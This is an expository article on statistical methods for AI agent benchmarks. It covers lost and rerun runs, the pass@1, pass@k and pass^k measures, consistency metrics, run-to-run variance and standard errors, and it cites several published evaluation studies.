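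Faults and success are probably related, because longer runs have more time to hit an outage and struggling agents often run for longer. If a fault strikes in 1% of ten-minute stretches, it spoils 1% of ten-minute runs but about 11% of two-hour runs. Masters and colleagues analysed public records of multi-agent systems and found that the median failed run used 78,523 tokens, compared with 11,586 for the median successful run. If each request to the model service has the same chance of failing, outages will mostly hit runs that were going badly, and dropping those runs will raise the score.

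Dropping runs spoiled by outages can also bias the score downward. On a task that takes hours of compiling, an agent that does the job properly is more exposed to outages than one that gives up early, so good runs are more likely to be dropped.

Anthropic reports that most of the tasks that crashed under the strict memory limit in its experiment would have failed anyway, because the agent was not on the way to a correct solution. If an agent passes 60% of all its runs, and the 5.8% that crashed would all have failed anyway, dropping the crashes would raise its score to almost 64%.

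The flat success rate between the strict and threefold settings is fairly weak evidence for this. If the crashed runs would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest, cutting the crash rate by 3.7 percentage points would have raised a 60% score by only about 2 points, which is close to the noise in the experiment. Anthropic's observations of the runs are more convincing.

### Reruns that inflate a score

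Replacing spoiled runs restores the number of attempts per task but does not remove the bias just described. If faults spoil more runs that would have failed than runs that would have passed, they will do the same to the replacements. Repeating each run in the 200-run example until no fault spoils it would still give about 54%.

A different problem arises when evaluators choose what to rerun after seeing the results. Suppose they look through the failures, find a share q of them suspicious, rerun those once and keep the new results. The agent passes a share p of its runs the first time. It fails the remaining 1 − p, of which a share q get a second chance, and a share p of those pass. The expected score is therefore

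p + (1 − p)qp

With p at 50% and q at 20%, the score rises to 55%. Rerunning every failure would raise it to 75%, the chance of at least one pass in two attempts. An equally good agent with no reruns would score 50%.

This can happen even if the evaluators sincerely believe that each rerun corrects a glitch. They looked for glitches only among the failures, and an agent with a true pass rate of 50% will pass half of its second attempts whether or not anything was wrong with the first. If they reran 20% of all runs, chosen without regard to the result, the expected score would stay at 50%.

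Version 1.1 of *Accelerate Bench* has a good rule against this. The team replaces a run only after an infrastructure failure or a failure of the model service that persists after retries. It chooses the replacement run in advance and uses the result, whatever it is. It also plans to release every run, including the failed and replaced ones.

For version 1.0, *Accelerate Bench* publishes a full account of the runs of eight agents, each of which needed three scored runs on every one of the 32 tasks:

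| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| Scored | 768 |
| Model service failed after all retries | 215 |
| Infrastructure cancelled the run | 108 |
| Infrastructure error during the run | 18 |
| Error of unclear origin | 4 |
| Grader failed or left no result | 4 |
| Replaced by a continuation of the same run | 13 |
| Valid, but not among the three most recent | 65 |

The middle five rows add up to 349 spoiled runs, or almost one for every two scored runs. The model service caused more than 60% of the spoiled runs. The final scores alone don't show how many runs were spoiled.

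The 65 valid runs went unscored because the team kept only the three most recent valid runs of each agent on each task. It did not consider scores when choosing which runs to keep. But a "most recent" rule can be abused, since an evaluator who dislikes a result can start another run and push the old one out. *Accelerate Bench* reports that the timing of replacements depended on which results were missing and whether the model service was available. Version 1.1 settles replacements in advance, so readers don't have to rely on that account.

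Continuing an interrupted run is cheaper than starting again, but it can give the agent extra time. In version 1.0, a continued run kept its history and got a new eight-hour limit. Among 91 continuations in an earlier set of runs, the original and the continuation together took a median of 2.9 hours, but ten exceeded the normal eight-hour limit in total.

### Keeping lost runs on record

Few benchmarks account for their lost runs. None of the 50 repositories that Masters and colleagues audited shows even a count of them beside its score. The auditors froze each repository at one version in April 2026 and traced what its code does when a model call fails, a grader crashes or a verdict is unreadable. They then rated each repository on a scale from 0 (all failures are visible beside the results) to 3 (a hidden failure directly changes a number that a paper would cite).

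No repository got a 0. Nine got a 1 because they log failures somewhere, 31 got a 2 because readers cannot see how many runs are missing, and 11 got a 3. (The total is 51 because one repository appears twice, with different ratings for different tests.)

The team chose 50 well-known repositories that calculate their own scores, rather than a random sample. Fifteen are frameworks for training models, whose scores may be seen mostly by their developers. The audit therefore doesn't show how common the problem is across all agent research, but it does cover much of the software behind well-known results, including SWE-bench, AgentBench, WebArena and τ-bench.

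If Masters and colleagues read SWE-bench's code correctly, it counts a run as a failure when the container fails, but removes the task from the denominator when the agent produces an empty patch. This would be backwards, because the agent is responsible for the empty patch and not for the container failure.

Masters and colleagues also measured how much missing patches can affect a comparison. They used two scaffolds, SWE-agent and Agentless, that had both run the same version of GPT-4o on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing patches count as failures and by 13.3 if they are excluded. The 2.3-point difference doesn't change which scaffold is ahead here, but it would be enough to reorder many closely ranked agents.

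Counting the missing patches as failures seems right, since producing a patch is the agent's job, unless there is evidence that the equipment caused them. That evidence may be hard to find. SWE-agent's code removes runs from the submission file if they exit early, for instance because they reached a cost limit. Someone with only that file cannot tell whether a patch is missing because the run reached the limit, the run crashed or the agent gave up.

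To preserve this information, Masters and colleagues propose the rollout card, a package that evaluators publish with a score. It contains the records of the runs, including their ending statuses and failures, and the reporting rules that produced the score. Each rule comes with a "drops manifest", a list of the data used, the runs excluded and the details discarded. Other researchers can then apply a different rule to the same runs. If evaluators cannot publish some records because of privacy or licensing, they note on the card what is missing and why.

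The team has built a version of the card into its open-source software and published 21 examples. Cards made from old public records can include only what the original researchers saved, so they omit any crash that nobody logged. The cards also don't prevent selective reporting, as Masters and colleagues acknowledge. An evaluator could still run an agent five times and make a card only for the best attempt. To rule that out, evaluators would need to register the planned runs before starting them.

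A leaderboard could adopt the most important part of the proposal without adopting the rest. For the invented agent, the entry could read: "45%; 20 runs planned, 18 valid, 2 infrastructure failures scored zero, no reruns; possible range 45–55%." If every entry gave these figures, readers could see whether one agent had lost far more runs than the others.

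## Three success rates from repeated runs: pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

The invented agent passed Task B in three of its five runs. That is good enough for a programmer who can test each attempt and discard the failures, but much worse for a customer who gets only one attempt, with a 40% chance of failure. Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k suit different users, and they can rank the same agents differently even when everyone agrees on which runs passed.

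### Counting groups of runs

Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. Its true chance of succeeding in a single run is p, which nobody knows exactly. If the runs are independent, all of k runs succeed with probability p^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Evaluators estimate these probabilities from the counts:

- pass@1 = c / n
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
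- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k different runs out of n, and it is zero when k is larger than n. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

On Task B, there are ten ways to choose three of the five runs. Only one of these groups consists entirely of passes, so pass^3 is 10%. Only two runs failed, so every group includes at least one pass and pass@3 is 100%. The table applies the formulas to all four tasks and counts every run that didn't pass as a failure.

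| Task | Passes | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 3 of 5 | 60% | 100% | 10% |
| C | 1 of 5 | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| D | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 9 of 20 | 45% | 65% | 27.5% |

Changing one verdict can affect the three measures differently. Counting the Task C run that hit the time limit as a pass raises pass@1 to 50% and pass@3 to 72.5%, but pass^3 stays at 27.5% because Task C would still have only two passes, and pass^3 requires three. One more pass on Task B would raise pass^3 to 35% but would not change pass@3. Disputed verdicts on hard tasks therefore mostly affect pass@k, while those on easy tasks mostly affect pass^k.

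The formulas only work if k is no larger than n, so five runs per task are not enough to estimate pass^8. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues study a way to use fewer runs by pooling information across tasks.

### Why the runs in a group must be different

Any three different runs are independent attempts, so they all succeed with probability p³. Averaging over every possible group of three uses all the data. The groups overlap, which affects how much the estimate varies, but its expected value is still p³. An estimator built this way is called a U-statistic, where the U stands for "unbiased" (*Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4*, 2025).

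The shortcut of raising the success rate c/n to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. It amounts to drawing k runs with replacement, so the same successful run can be drawn more than once, and each repeat is certain to be a success.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on each of two independent attempts, so the true pass^2 is 25%. The shortcut of squaring the observed success rate gives 100% if both attempts succeed (a 25% chance), 25% if only one succeeds (a 50% chance), and zero if both fail. Its average estimate is therefore 37.5%. The counting formula gives 100% if both attempts succeed and zero otherwise, so its average estimate is exactly 25%.

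The shortcut underestimates pass@k instead, because it can draw the same failed run more than once. In the same example, its average estimate is 62.5%, while the true pass@2 is 75%.

On the invented data, cubing each task's observed rate and averaging the results gives a pass^3 of 30.6% instead of 27.5%. Cubing the overall average of 45% gives 9.1%, a much larger error, because it assumes a 45% chance on every task, although the agent always passes Task A and never passes Task D. Calculating pass@3 from the overall average gives 83.4% instead of 65%. More runs per task would shrink the error from cubing each task's rate, but not the error from using the overall average.

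### From code generation to customer service

*PythonSaga* (2024), a benchmark for code-writing models, traces pass@k to work by Kulal and colleagues in 2019. In their version, a model writes k programs for each problem and solves the problem if any of them passes all the tests. The result depends heavily on luck. Mark Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the counting formula, which lets evaluators generate more than k programs and average over groups of k. The formula also allows fair comparisons between results based on different numbers of programs. For example, the developers of the model StarCoder generated 200 programs per problem for open models and 20 for models available only through an API. The shortcut would have biased these two sets of results by different amounts.

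Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI built a model that solved 28.8% of the problems in their HumanEval benchmark when it wrote one program for each, and 70.2% when it could write 100. This increase is useful in programming because people can run tests to find a program that works, and the other 99 use only computing time.

If a customer-service agent cancels the wrong flight, nobody can discard that attempt and keep a better one. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, with τ-bench in 2024. GPT-4o, then the best model on the benchmark, passed 61.2% of runs on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. If it had had the same 61.2% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally.

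Much of the variation between those runs probably came from the simulated customer. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and Yao and colleagues set it to zero for the agent and one for the customer. The customer wants the same thing in every run but words it differently. Pass^k on τ-bench therefore measures how well an agent handles different conversations about the same request.

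An agent can behave differently from one run to the next even at a temperature of zero. *VitaBench* (2025), a benchmark of interactive tasks in real-world applications, ran each task four times at that setting. In one group of tasks, the model LongCat-Flash-Chat had an average success rate of 50.5%. It solved 84% of those tasks at least once but only 15% all four times.

### Twenty runs per task

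*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on Microsoft's Thinkingbox benchmark, with 20 runs on each of 507 tasks. The agents handle requests for invented organizations such as an online shop, a hotel chain and a car insurer. The set-up resembles τ-bench's, but Li and colleagues also required every task's grader to reject an agent that does nothing.

The table shows seven of the models. The last column is calculated from the number of tasks each model passed in all 20 runs. When k equals n, the unbiased formula counts only these tasks.

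| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20, published | pass^20, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 10.9% | 7.5% |

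The two pass^20 columns differ because Li and colleagues chose to use the shortcut. They acknowledge that it is biased, but argue that the unbiased formula gives zero to any task with fewer than k successes, so it barely distinguishes between models on difficult tasks.

This isn't a very good reason, because an agent that passes a task 12 times out of 20 has almost no chance of passing it 20 times in a row, so a score of zero is about right. The shortcut's extra points come mainly from tasks with 17 to 19 passes. Using the unbiased formula with a smaller k would give finer distinctions without the bias. For pass^5, it gives 75% to a task with 19 passes out of 20 and 5% to a task with 12.

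Claude Opus 5 appears to be an exception in the published figures. Its 47.53% matches 241/507, the share of tasks it passed every time, and the shortcut would almost certainly have given a higher figure. If so, the published column mixes one unbiased figure with 17 inflated ones. Opus leads GPT-6 Astra by 0.6 points in that column but by 2.0 points on the unbiased measure.

Pass^20 is also very sensitive to faults outside the agent. Li and colleagues count API and other system errors as failures. If outages spoil 1% of runs at random, an agent that would otherwise never fail has a pass@1 of 99% but a pass^20 of only 82%. A mistake by the simulated customer can also make a run fail. Two language models reviewed 19,390 customer messages and flagged 6.3% for making unsupported claims or contradicting the customer's instructions or the conversation so far. Human reviewers confirmed only about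 half of a sample of those flags, so the true rate may be lower, but even rare mistakes can lower pass^20.

### Two agents with the same average

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by less than one point on pass@1, but Astra's results were more consistent across the 20 runs. Astra passed 231 tasks every time, failed 147 every time, and had mixed results on 129. Kimi-K3 passed 68 tasks every time, failed 31 every time, and had mixed results on 408. Kimi-K3 has the highest pass@20 of all 18 models, and Astra has the second-highest pass^20.

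Which is better depends on what the user can do about failures. A company could test Astra, find the kinds of request it can't handle, and send those to human staff. This would help much less with Kimi-K3, because a request that worked in testing may well fail next week. Kimi-K3 would be better if the company could check each result and safely try again, since retries would hardly help Astra.

If an agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest, its pass@1, pass@k and pass^k are equal for every k. The do-nothing agent on τ-bench's airline tasks is like this. Its pass^k stays at 38% as k grows, so at a large enough k it can score higher than a capable agent that sometimes makes mistakes. A high pass^k therefore doesn't show that an agent is capable unless its passes are genuine.

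### Solving a task without knowing it

When one of several attempts succeeds, the benchmark's grader can identify which one, but a user often can't. If an agent produces three different answers to a question and the user picks one at random, the chance of picking a correct one is pass@1. A majority vote helps only if the right answer is the most common.

An agent's behaviour may not help a user much in choosing between attempts. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 84.9% of them, the agent ended the conversation cleanly, with a closing message that didn't ask a question. In 67.2% of all the failed runs, it had also changed something in the database, and its last tool call had returned no explicit error. A user who judged runs by these signs would have accepted about two-thirds of the failures.

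Even someone who can perfectly recognise a success can't safely rerun a task if attempts can't be undone, since three attempts at refunding a customer could produce three refunds. Pass@k describes what a user can get from an agent only if someone can recognise a success and discard the failures without unacceptable expense or harm. Otherwise, it measures whether the agent can do the task at all. That is still useful to developers, because a task that an agent solves once in 20 runs is a more promising training target than one it never solves.

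The worst misuse is to publish the best of k attempts as if it were a single-run score. The invented agent's pass@1 is 45%, but a developer who gave it three attempts per task and counted the task as passed if any attempt succeeded would report about 65%. Readers would then compare that figure with other agents' pass@1.

A scaffold can have the model write three patches, run its own tests on them, and submit one. This counts as a single run by a more expensive agent, so its success rate is a legitimate pass@1. The scaffold must not use the benchmark's hidden grader to choose the patch, because the agent won't have that grader in real use. The developer should also publish the cost, so that readers can see that the agent needed three times as many attempts as its rivals.

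### Objections to pass^k

Pass^k falls as k grows, unless the agent never fails on the tasks it can do. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 66% and a pass^20 of 36%. Choosing a large k can therefore make the agent look unreliable, even though its success rate on each run is still 95%. A large k has the opposite effect on pass@k, where it can make even a weak agent look good.

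That is a good argument against quoting pass^k without pass@1, or comparing scores with different values of k, but comparisons at the same k are still informative. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 differ by about one point on pass@1 and by 22 points on the unbiased pass^20. The arithmetic applies equally to both, so the extra gap must come from how their failures are spread across tasks. Evaluators can also plot pass^k for every k up to n, as Li and colleagues do, so that readers don't have to rely on a single choice of k.

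Like pass@1 and every other measure based on pass/fail verdicts, pass^k treats all failures alike. An agent that politely declines a difficult request and one that deletes the customer's account both fail the run. The remedy is to measure severity separately. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a language model to identify rule violations in each run and rate how harmful they are. They keep the resulting safety score out of their overall average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

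The most serious objection to pass^k is that it repeats the same task, whereas a company's next 20 customers will bring 20 different requests. If each customer brings a randomly chosen task, the chance that the agent serves k of them without a failure is pass@1 raised to the power k. The 9.1% from cubing the invented agent's overall average is therefore its chance of serving three random customers in a row, although it is a wrong estimate of pass^3. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 would each have less than one chance in 40,000 of serving 20 random customers in a row. Astra's far better pass^20 gives it almost no advantage on this measure, and the two agents would also fail about the same number of customers over a year.

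Defenders of pass^k can reply that many customers do bring the same request. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund in three of five attempts under identical conditions. Customers with equal claims would get different answers, which could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal action. Repeated success also matters to a developer who has tested a request once and wants to know whether it will work again.

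These replies justify publishing pass^k, but not treating it as the probability of a day without failures. It shows how well success on a task today predicts success on the same task tomorrow. A company that must accept every request and can't redirect the difficult ones should pay more attention to pass@1 and to how severe the failures are.

### Measuring consistency by itself

Pass^k mixes ability with consistency, since an agent needs both to score well. Rabanser and colleagues tried to separate the two. Their outcome consistency for one task is

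(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs that passed. The score is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes exactly half the time. The formula comes from the variance of a pass/fail result, p̂(1 − p̂), which is never more than 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p̂ − 1)².

The invented agent's outcome consistency is 1 on Task A, 0.04 on B, 0.36 on C and 1 on D, for an average of 0.60. Task D raises the average as much as Task A does, even though the agent never completed Task D. An agent that failed every run would also score 1. Outcome consistency is therefore meaningless as a measure of quality unless accuracy is reported with it.

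Consistent failure can raise a real agent's consistency score too. On the dashboard page *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent with 32.1% accuracy scores 0.69 for outcome consistency, while one with 78.5% accuracy scores 0.50. The comparison is not entirely fair. The scores match the share of tasks on which all runs agreed, so they probably predate Rabanser and colleagues' correction to their formula. The weaker agent's accuracy also suggests that it was run three times per task rather than five, which makes full agreement more likely.

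The corrected formula still inflates scores when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but random variation makes the split between successes and failures look uneven, so it scores 0.20 on average with five runs and 0.33 with three.

Three further measures ignore whether the run passed and look at how the agent worked:

- Distributional trajectory consistency compares how often the agent used each type of action. A coding agent scores well if every run has a similar mix of reading, editing and testing.
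- Sequential trajectory consistency compares the order of the actions, by counting the changes needed to turn one run's sequence into another's.
- Resource consistency compares the time, money and API calls that the runs used. An agent that needs 1,000 tokens one day and 50,000 the next for the same request scores badly.

Whether these are desirable depends on the task. An auditor may want an agent to follow the same steps every time, while someone asking for new product ideas wants variety. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out a measure when it conflicts with the agent's purpose.

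Consistency is one of four dimensions in their framework, along with robustness, predictability and safety. Robustness covers faults, changes in data formats and rephrased instructions. Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Testing with rephrased instructions partly addresses the complaint that pass^k only repeats one task, although it changes the wording of a request and not its substance.

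### Whether agents have become more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task, on the GAIA assistant questions and the 26 valid airline tasks of τ-bench. Accuracy rose steadily over the period. Overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. HAL's *Key Findings* page suggests that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary more.

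Newer models were better at estimating how often they succeed and broke fewer rules, but they were not consistently better at identifying which tasks they had failed. Most models handled injected faults such as tool timeouts well, but some did noticeably worse when the same instruction was reworded.

Two later models on HAL's dashboard differ much more in accuracy than in consistency. *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829. *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 60.3% and 0.795 for the older model. The figures fit three runs per task. If each task was run three times, all three runs had the same outcome on 21 of the 26 tasks for GPT-5.5 and on 20 for GPT-5.2, so a single task accounts for the difference in consistency.

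GPT-5.5 may still be more dependable than GPT-5.2, because outcome consistency gives an agent as much credit for failing a task on every run as for passing it on every run. An agent whose success rate rose from 10% to 90% on every task would have the same outcome consistency before and after, 0.64, but its pass^5 would rise from almost zero to 59%. Anyone who relied on that agent would call it more reliable. The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy therefore depends partly on how consistency is defined.

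Rabanser and colleagues chose this definition because they wanted a measure that doesn't simply rise with ability. They accept that a perfect agent would also be perfectly consistent, but note that current agents are far from perfect and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are an example. The definition is much better for comparing agents of similar accuracy than for comparing a weak old model with a strong new one.

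The settings may also have put newer models at a disadvantage. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but users can't change the temperature of reasoning models, so those ran at their default settings. Some of their inconsistency could come from this difference.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, reach a more favourable conclusion about stronger models. They ran some of their agents, which look for the causes of failures in large software systems, three times on each of 90 cases. They separated accuracy that recurs across runs from accuracy that appears only in some. A stronger model mainly increased the recurring part, while a scaffold that let the model investigate over several turns mainly extended what the agent could solve at all. The contrast with Rabanser and colleagues probably comes partly from different definitions,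 since Bi and colleagues give no credit for failing the same case every time.

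## How much scores vary between runs, and how many runs are needed

The invented agent passed 9 of its 20 runs. If it attempted the same four tasks five more times each, it might well pass 7 or 11, with no change to the agent. The size of this variation matters when ranking agents whose scores differ by only a point or two.

### Where the variation comes from

Most of the variation between runs comes from sampling. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one partly at random, and an agent may do this many thousands of times in a run. One different token can lead to a different tool call, and the model then reads a different result before it continues.

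Runs can differ even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A model service handles many requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

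In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the model Qwen3-32B twice at a temperature of zero on a task that required a new method in one of the classes of Django, a Python framework for websites. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search", searched a single file, put the method in the wrong place and broke the program. The other continued with "Let me check", searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

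Simulated customers, such as those in τ-bench, also add variation. So do environments, since a live website can change overnight and a command can time out on a busy machine. Long tasks give these differences more chances to affect the score. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where agents use business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. Scores varied most on complex tasks that involved several applications. *SaaS-Bench* attributes this to the larger number of decisions, and to agents that take a bad approach and don't have enough steps left to recover.

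Repeating runs under the same test conditions won't reveal how those conditions affect an agent's average score. Anthropic's experiment, for example, showed that a tighter memory limit shifts that average.

### Ten runs of the same benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the variation by running all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times in each of 12 configurations, for 60,000 runs in total. They paired each of three models with two scaffolds, R2E-Gym and their own minimal nano-agent, and ran each pair at its usual temperature and at temperature zero. The models were Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding; and Mistral's larger Devstral 2.

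The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym averaged 23.9% at its usual temperature, but single runs of the benchmark ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who published only the best of the ten would have reported a score 2.5 points above the average.

The gap between the best and worst scores grows with the number of runs, so the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the average, is a better measure of variation. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single-run scores of the same agent differ by three points or more about 16% of the time. This supports the warning by Bjarnason and colleagues that a reported improvement of two or three points may be luck.

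Scores vary more between runs on smaller benchmarks. With 50 tasks (the size of τ-bench's airline set) instead of 500, the same agent behaviour would produce a standard deviation of nearly five points.

Setting the temperature to zero raised the standard deviation in four of the six pairs of model and scaffold and reduced it in none. It also cut DeepSWE-preview's average in nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%. This agent's runs did stay identical for longer, with the median position of the first different token moving from 5 to 56. But that is still very early in a long run, and the difference can affect everything the model writes afterwards.

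The repeated runs also show how much retries could help and how few tasks an agent solves dependably. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of only 15.5%. Devstral 2 in nano-agent was steadier, with 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. (The paper's introduction gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance. That figure is actually the largest gap between pass@5 and pass@1, so it understates the full distance, which is 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview.)

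These standard deviations won't apply to every agent. Run-to-run noise is greatest when an agent solves many of the tasks about half the time, and the three models averaged between 16% and 64%. If an agent solves nearly everything or nearly nothing, its score has less room to vary.

### The same tasks again, or new tasks

In guidance from February 2026, NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well an agent would score if it attempted the same tasks again, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on other tasks of the same kind. Developers who have changed a prompt may only want to know benchmark accuracy. A company choosing an agent wants to know generalized accuracy, because its customers will bring requests that aren't in the benchmark. According to Executive Gov, NIST considers conflating different measures of performance a common flaw in benchmark reports.

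The uncertainty is different for each. Suppose an agent attempts N tasks m times each. Let W be the within-task variance, which is the average variance between runs of one task, and B the between-task variance, which measures how much the agent's true success rate differs from task to task. The variance of the benchmark score is then

same tasks: W / (N × m)

new tasks: B / N + W / (N × m)

The square root of each is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the quantity it estimates. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score. More runs shrink only the part with W. The part with B remains because repeating the same tasks doesn't show how the agent would do on tasks it has never attempted.

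Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, measured both variances. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks with scores from 0 to 1. B was 0.143 and W was 0.040, which gives these standard errors:

| Runs per task | Same tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 points | 4.6 points |
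| 5 | 1.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.1 points |

Five runs instead of one halve the uncertainty about these 87 tasks but barely affect the uncertainty about new ones.

Evaluators can calculate the standard error for new tasks without separating B from W. They average each task's runs, take the standard deviation of those averages, and divide it by the square root of N. The invented agent's task averages are 100%, 60%, 20% and 0%, which have a standard deviation of 44 points. The standard error of its 45% score is therefore 22 points for new tasks, compared with about 7 points for the same four tasks.

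An agent's score can be uncertain even if it doesn't vary between runs. An agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks every time, but its score on 50 new tasks written in the same way could easily be 30% or 45%.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that error estimates should nearly always account for the choice of tasks, because readers care about the ability behind a score. The exceptions are lists of tasks that matter in themselves, such as famous open problems. Many benchmarks publish only the error from repeated runs on the same tasks. *RecurSciBench* (2026), which tests agents that try to improve themselves at scientific research, states that it does this. One of its agents, EvoScientist, scored 0.505 before a round of self-improvement and 0.509 after it, with standard errors of 0.006 and 0.004. Because the gain is smaller than the noise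 between runs, these errors are enough to show that the results don't establish an improvement. If the gain had been larger, they would not have been enough to show that it extends to new tasks.

The wider error assumes that the benchmark's tasks are a random sample of the tasks people care about, but designers rarely choose them that way. More attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. A company whose requests differ from the benchmark's should therefore treat even the 4.2-point error as optimistic. Benchmark designers can publish both errors, provided they label them.

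W can be hard to estimate. In the campaign with 87 tasks, Sonnet's result varied between pass, partial credit and fail on 25.3% of them. When Sediqin and colleagues repeated 50 of those tasks in a separate campaign with the same settings, the share was 46.0%. They take this as a sign that five runs are a small sample. The model service may also have changed between the campaigns, in which case runs made close together would understate the variation a user sees over several months.

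### Runs of one task are not independent evidence

A common mistake is to count every run as a separate observation. Milletarì and Kundu show the effect in simulated data with 20 tasks, 20 runs per task, and an overall success rate of 48%. Treating the results as 400 independent observations gives a standard error of 2.5 points. Averaging the runs within each task and calculating the error from the 20 averages gives 7.3 points, almost three times as much. With 100 runs per task, the first estimate shrinks further, while the second stays about the same.

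Statisticians call this clustering. Twenty runs of one task share whatever makes that task easy or hard for the agent, so they provide little information about a twenty-first task. (For the question about the same tasks, the tasks' differences don't matter, and only the variation within each task counts.)

Tasks can also form clusters. The 507 tasks in Thinkingbox come from only five invented businesses. Milletarì and Kundu's framework is called hierarchical because it applies the same formula again one level up, with businesses in place of tasks. An evaluator predicting how an agent would do in a sixth business has only five observations, no matter how many tasks and runs each business includes.

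### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Two agents usually attempt the same tasks, and hard tasks tend to lower both scores. A paired comparison cancels out this shared difficulty by subtracting one agent's average score from the other's on each task. Evaluators then calculate the standard error of those differences.

Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, and two typical models that solve about half of them.

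| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many runs averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many runs averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging work best together because pairing removes much of the variation between tasks and averaging reduces the variation between runs, which is usually most of what remains. Repeated runs therefore help much more when comparing two similar agents than when estimating one agent's score on new tasks.

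Unlike HumanEval, SWE-bench Verified tests agents, and Wang found the same pattern there when comparing two training runs that started from the same model. With one result per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Averaging over five consecutive stages of training raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

Milletarì and Kundu compare Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on Thinkingbox, with 20 runs per task. On the 104 banking tasks, the model's success rate rose from 47.9% (standard error 3.0 points) to 62.4% (standard error 3.4 points). The published standard error for the 14.5-point gain is 1.2 points, compared with 4.5 points if the two scores are treated as independent.

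Pairing explains only part of that reduction. Judging from the other published figures, the 1.2-point error reflects only run-to-run noise, so it applies only to the same 104 tasks. The error for new banking tasks must be larger, because the training clearly helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The observed success rate rose on 69 tasks and fell on 28. A gain of 14.5 points would probably still be distinguishable from zero with a larger error, but many reported gains wouldn't be.

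Paired comparisons need every agent's result on every task. A leaderboard that publishes only totals prevents its readers from making them.

### How many runs would settle a three-point difference

A power calculation gives the amount of data needed to detect a difference of a chosen size. By convention, evaluators accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These choices give the multiplier 2.8 in the formulas below, which is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, two values from the normal distribution.

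For the same tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of complete runs of the benchmark that each agent needs as

2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

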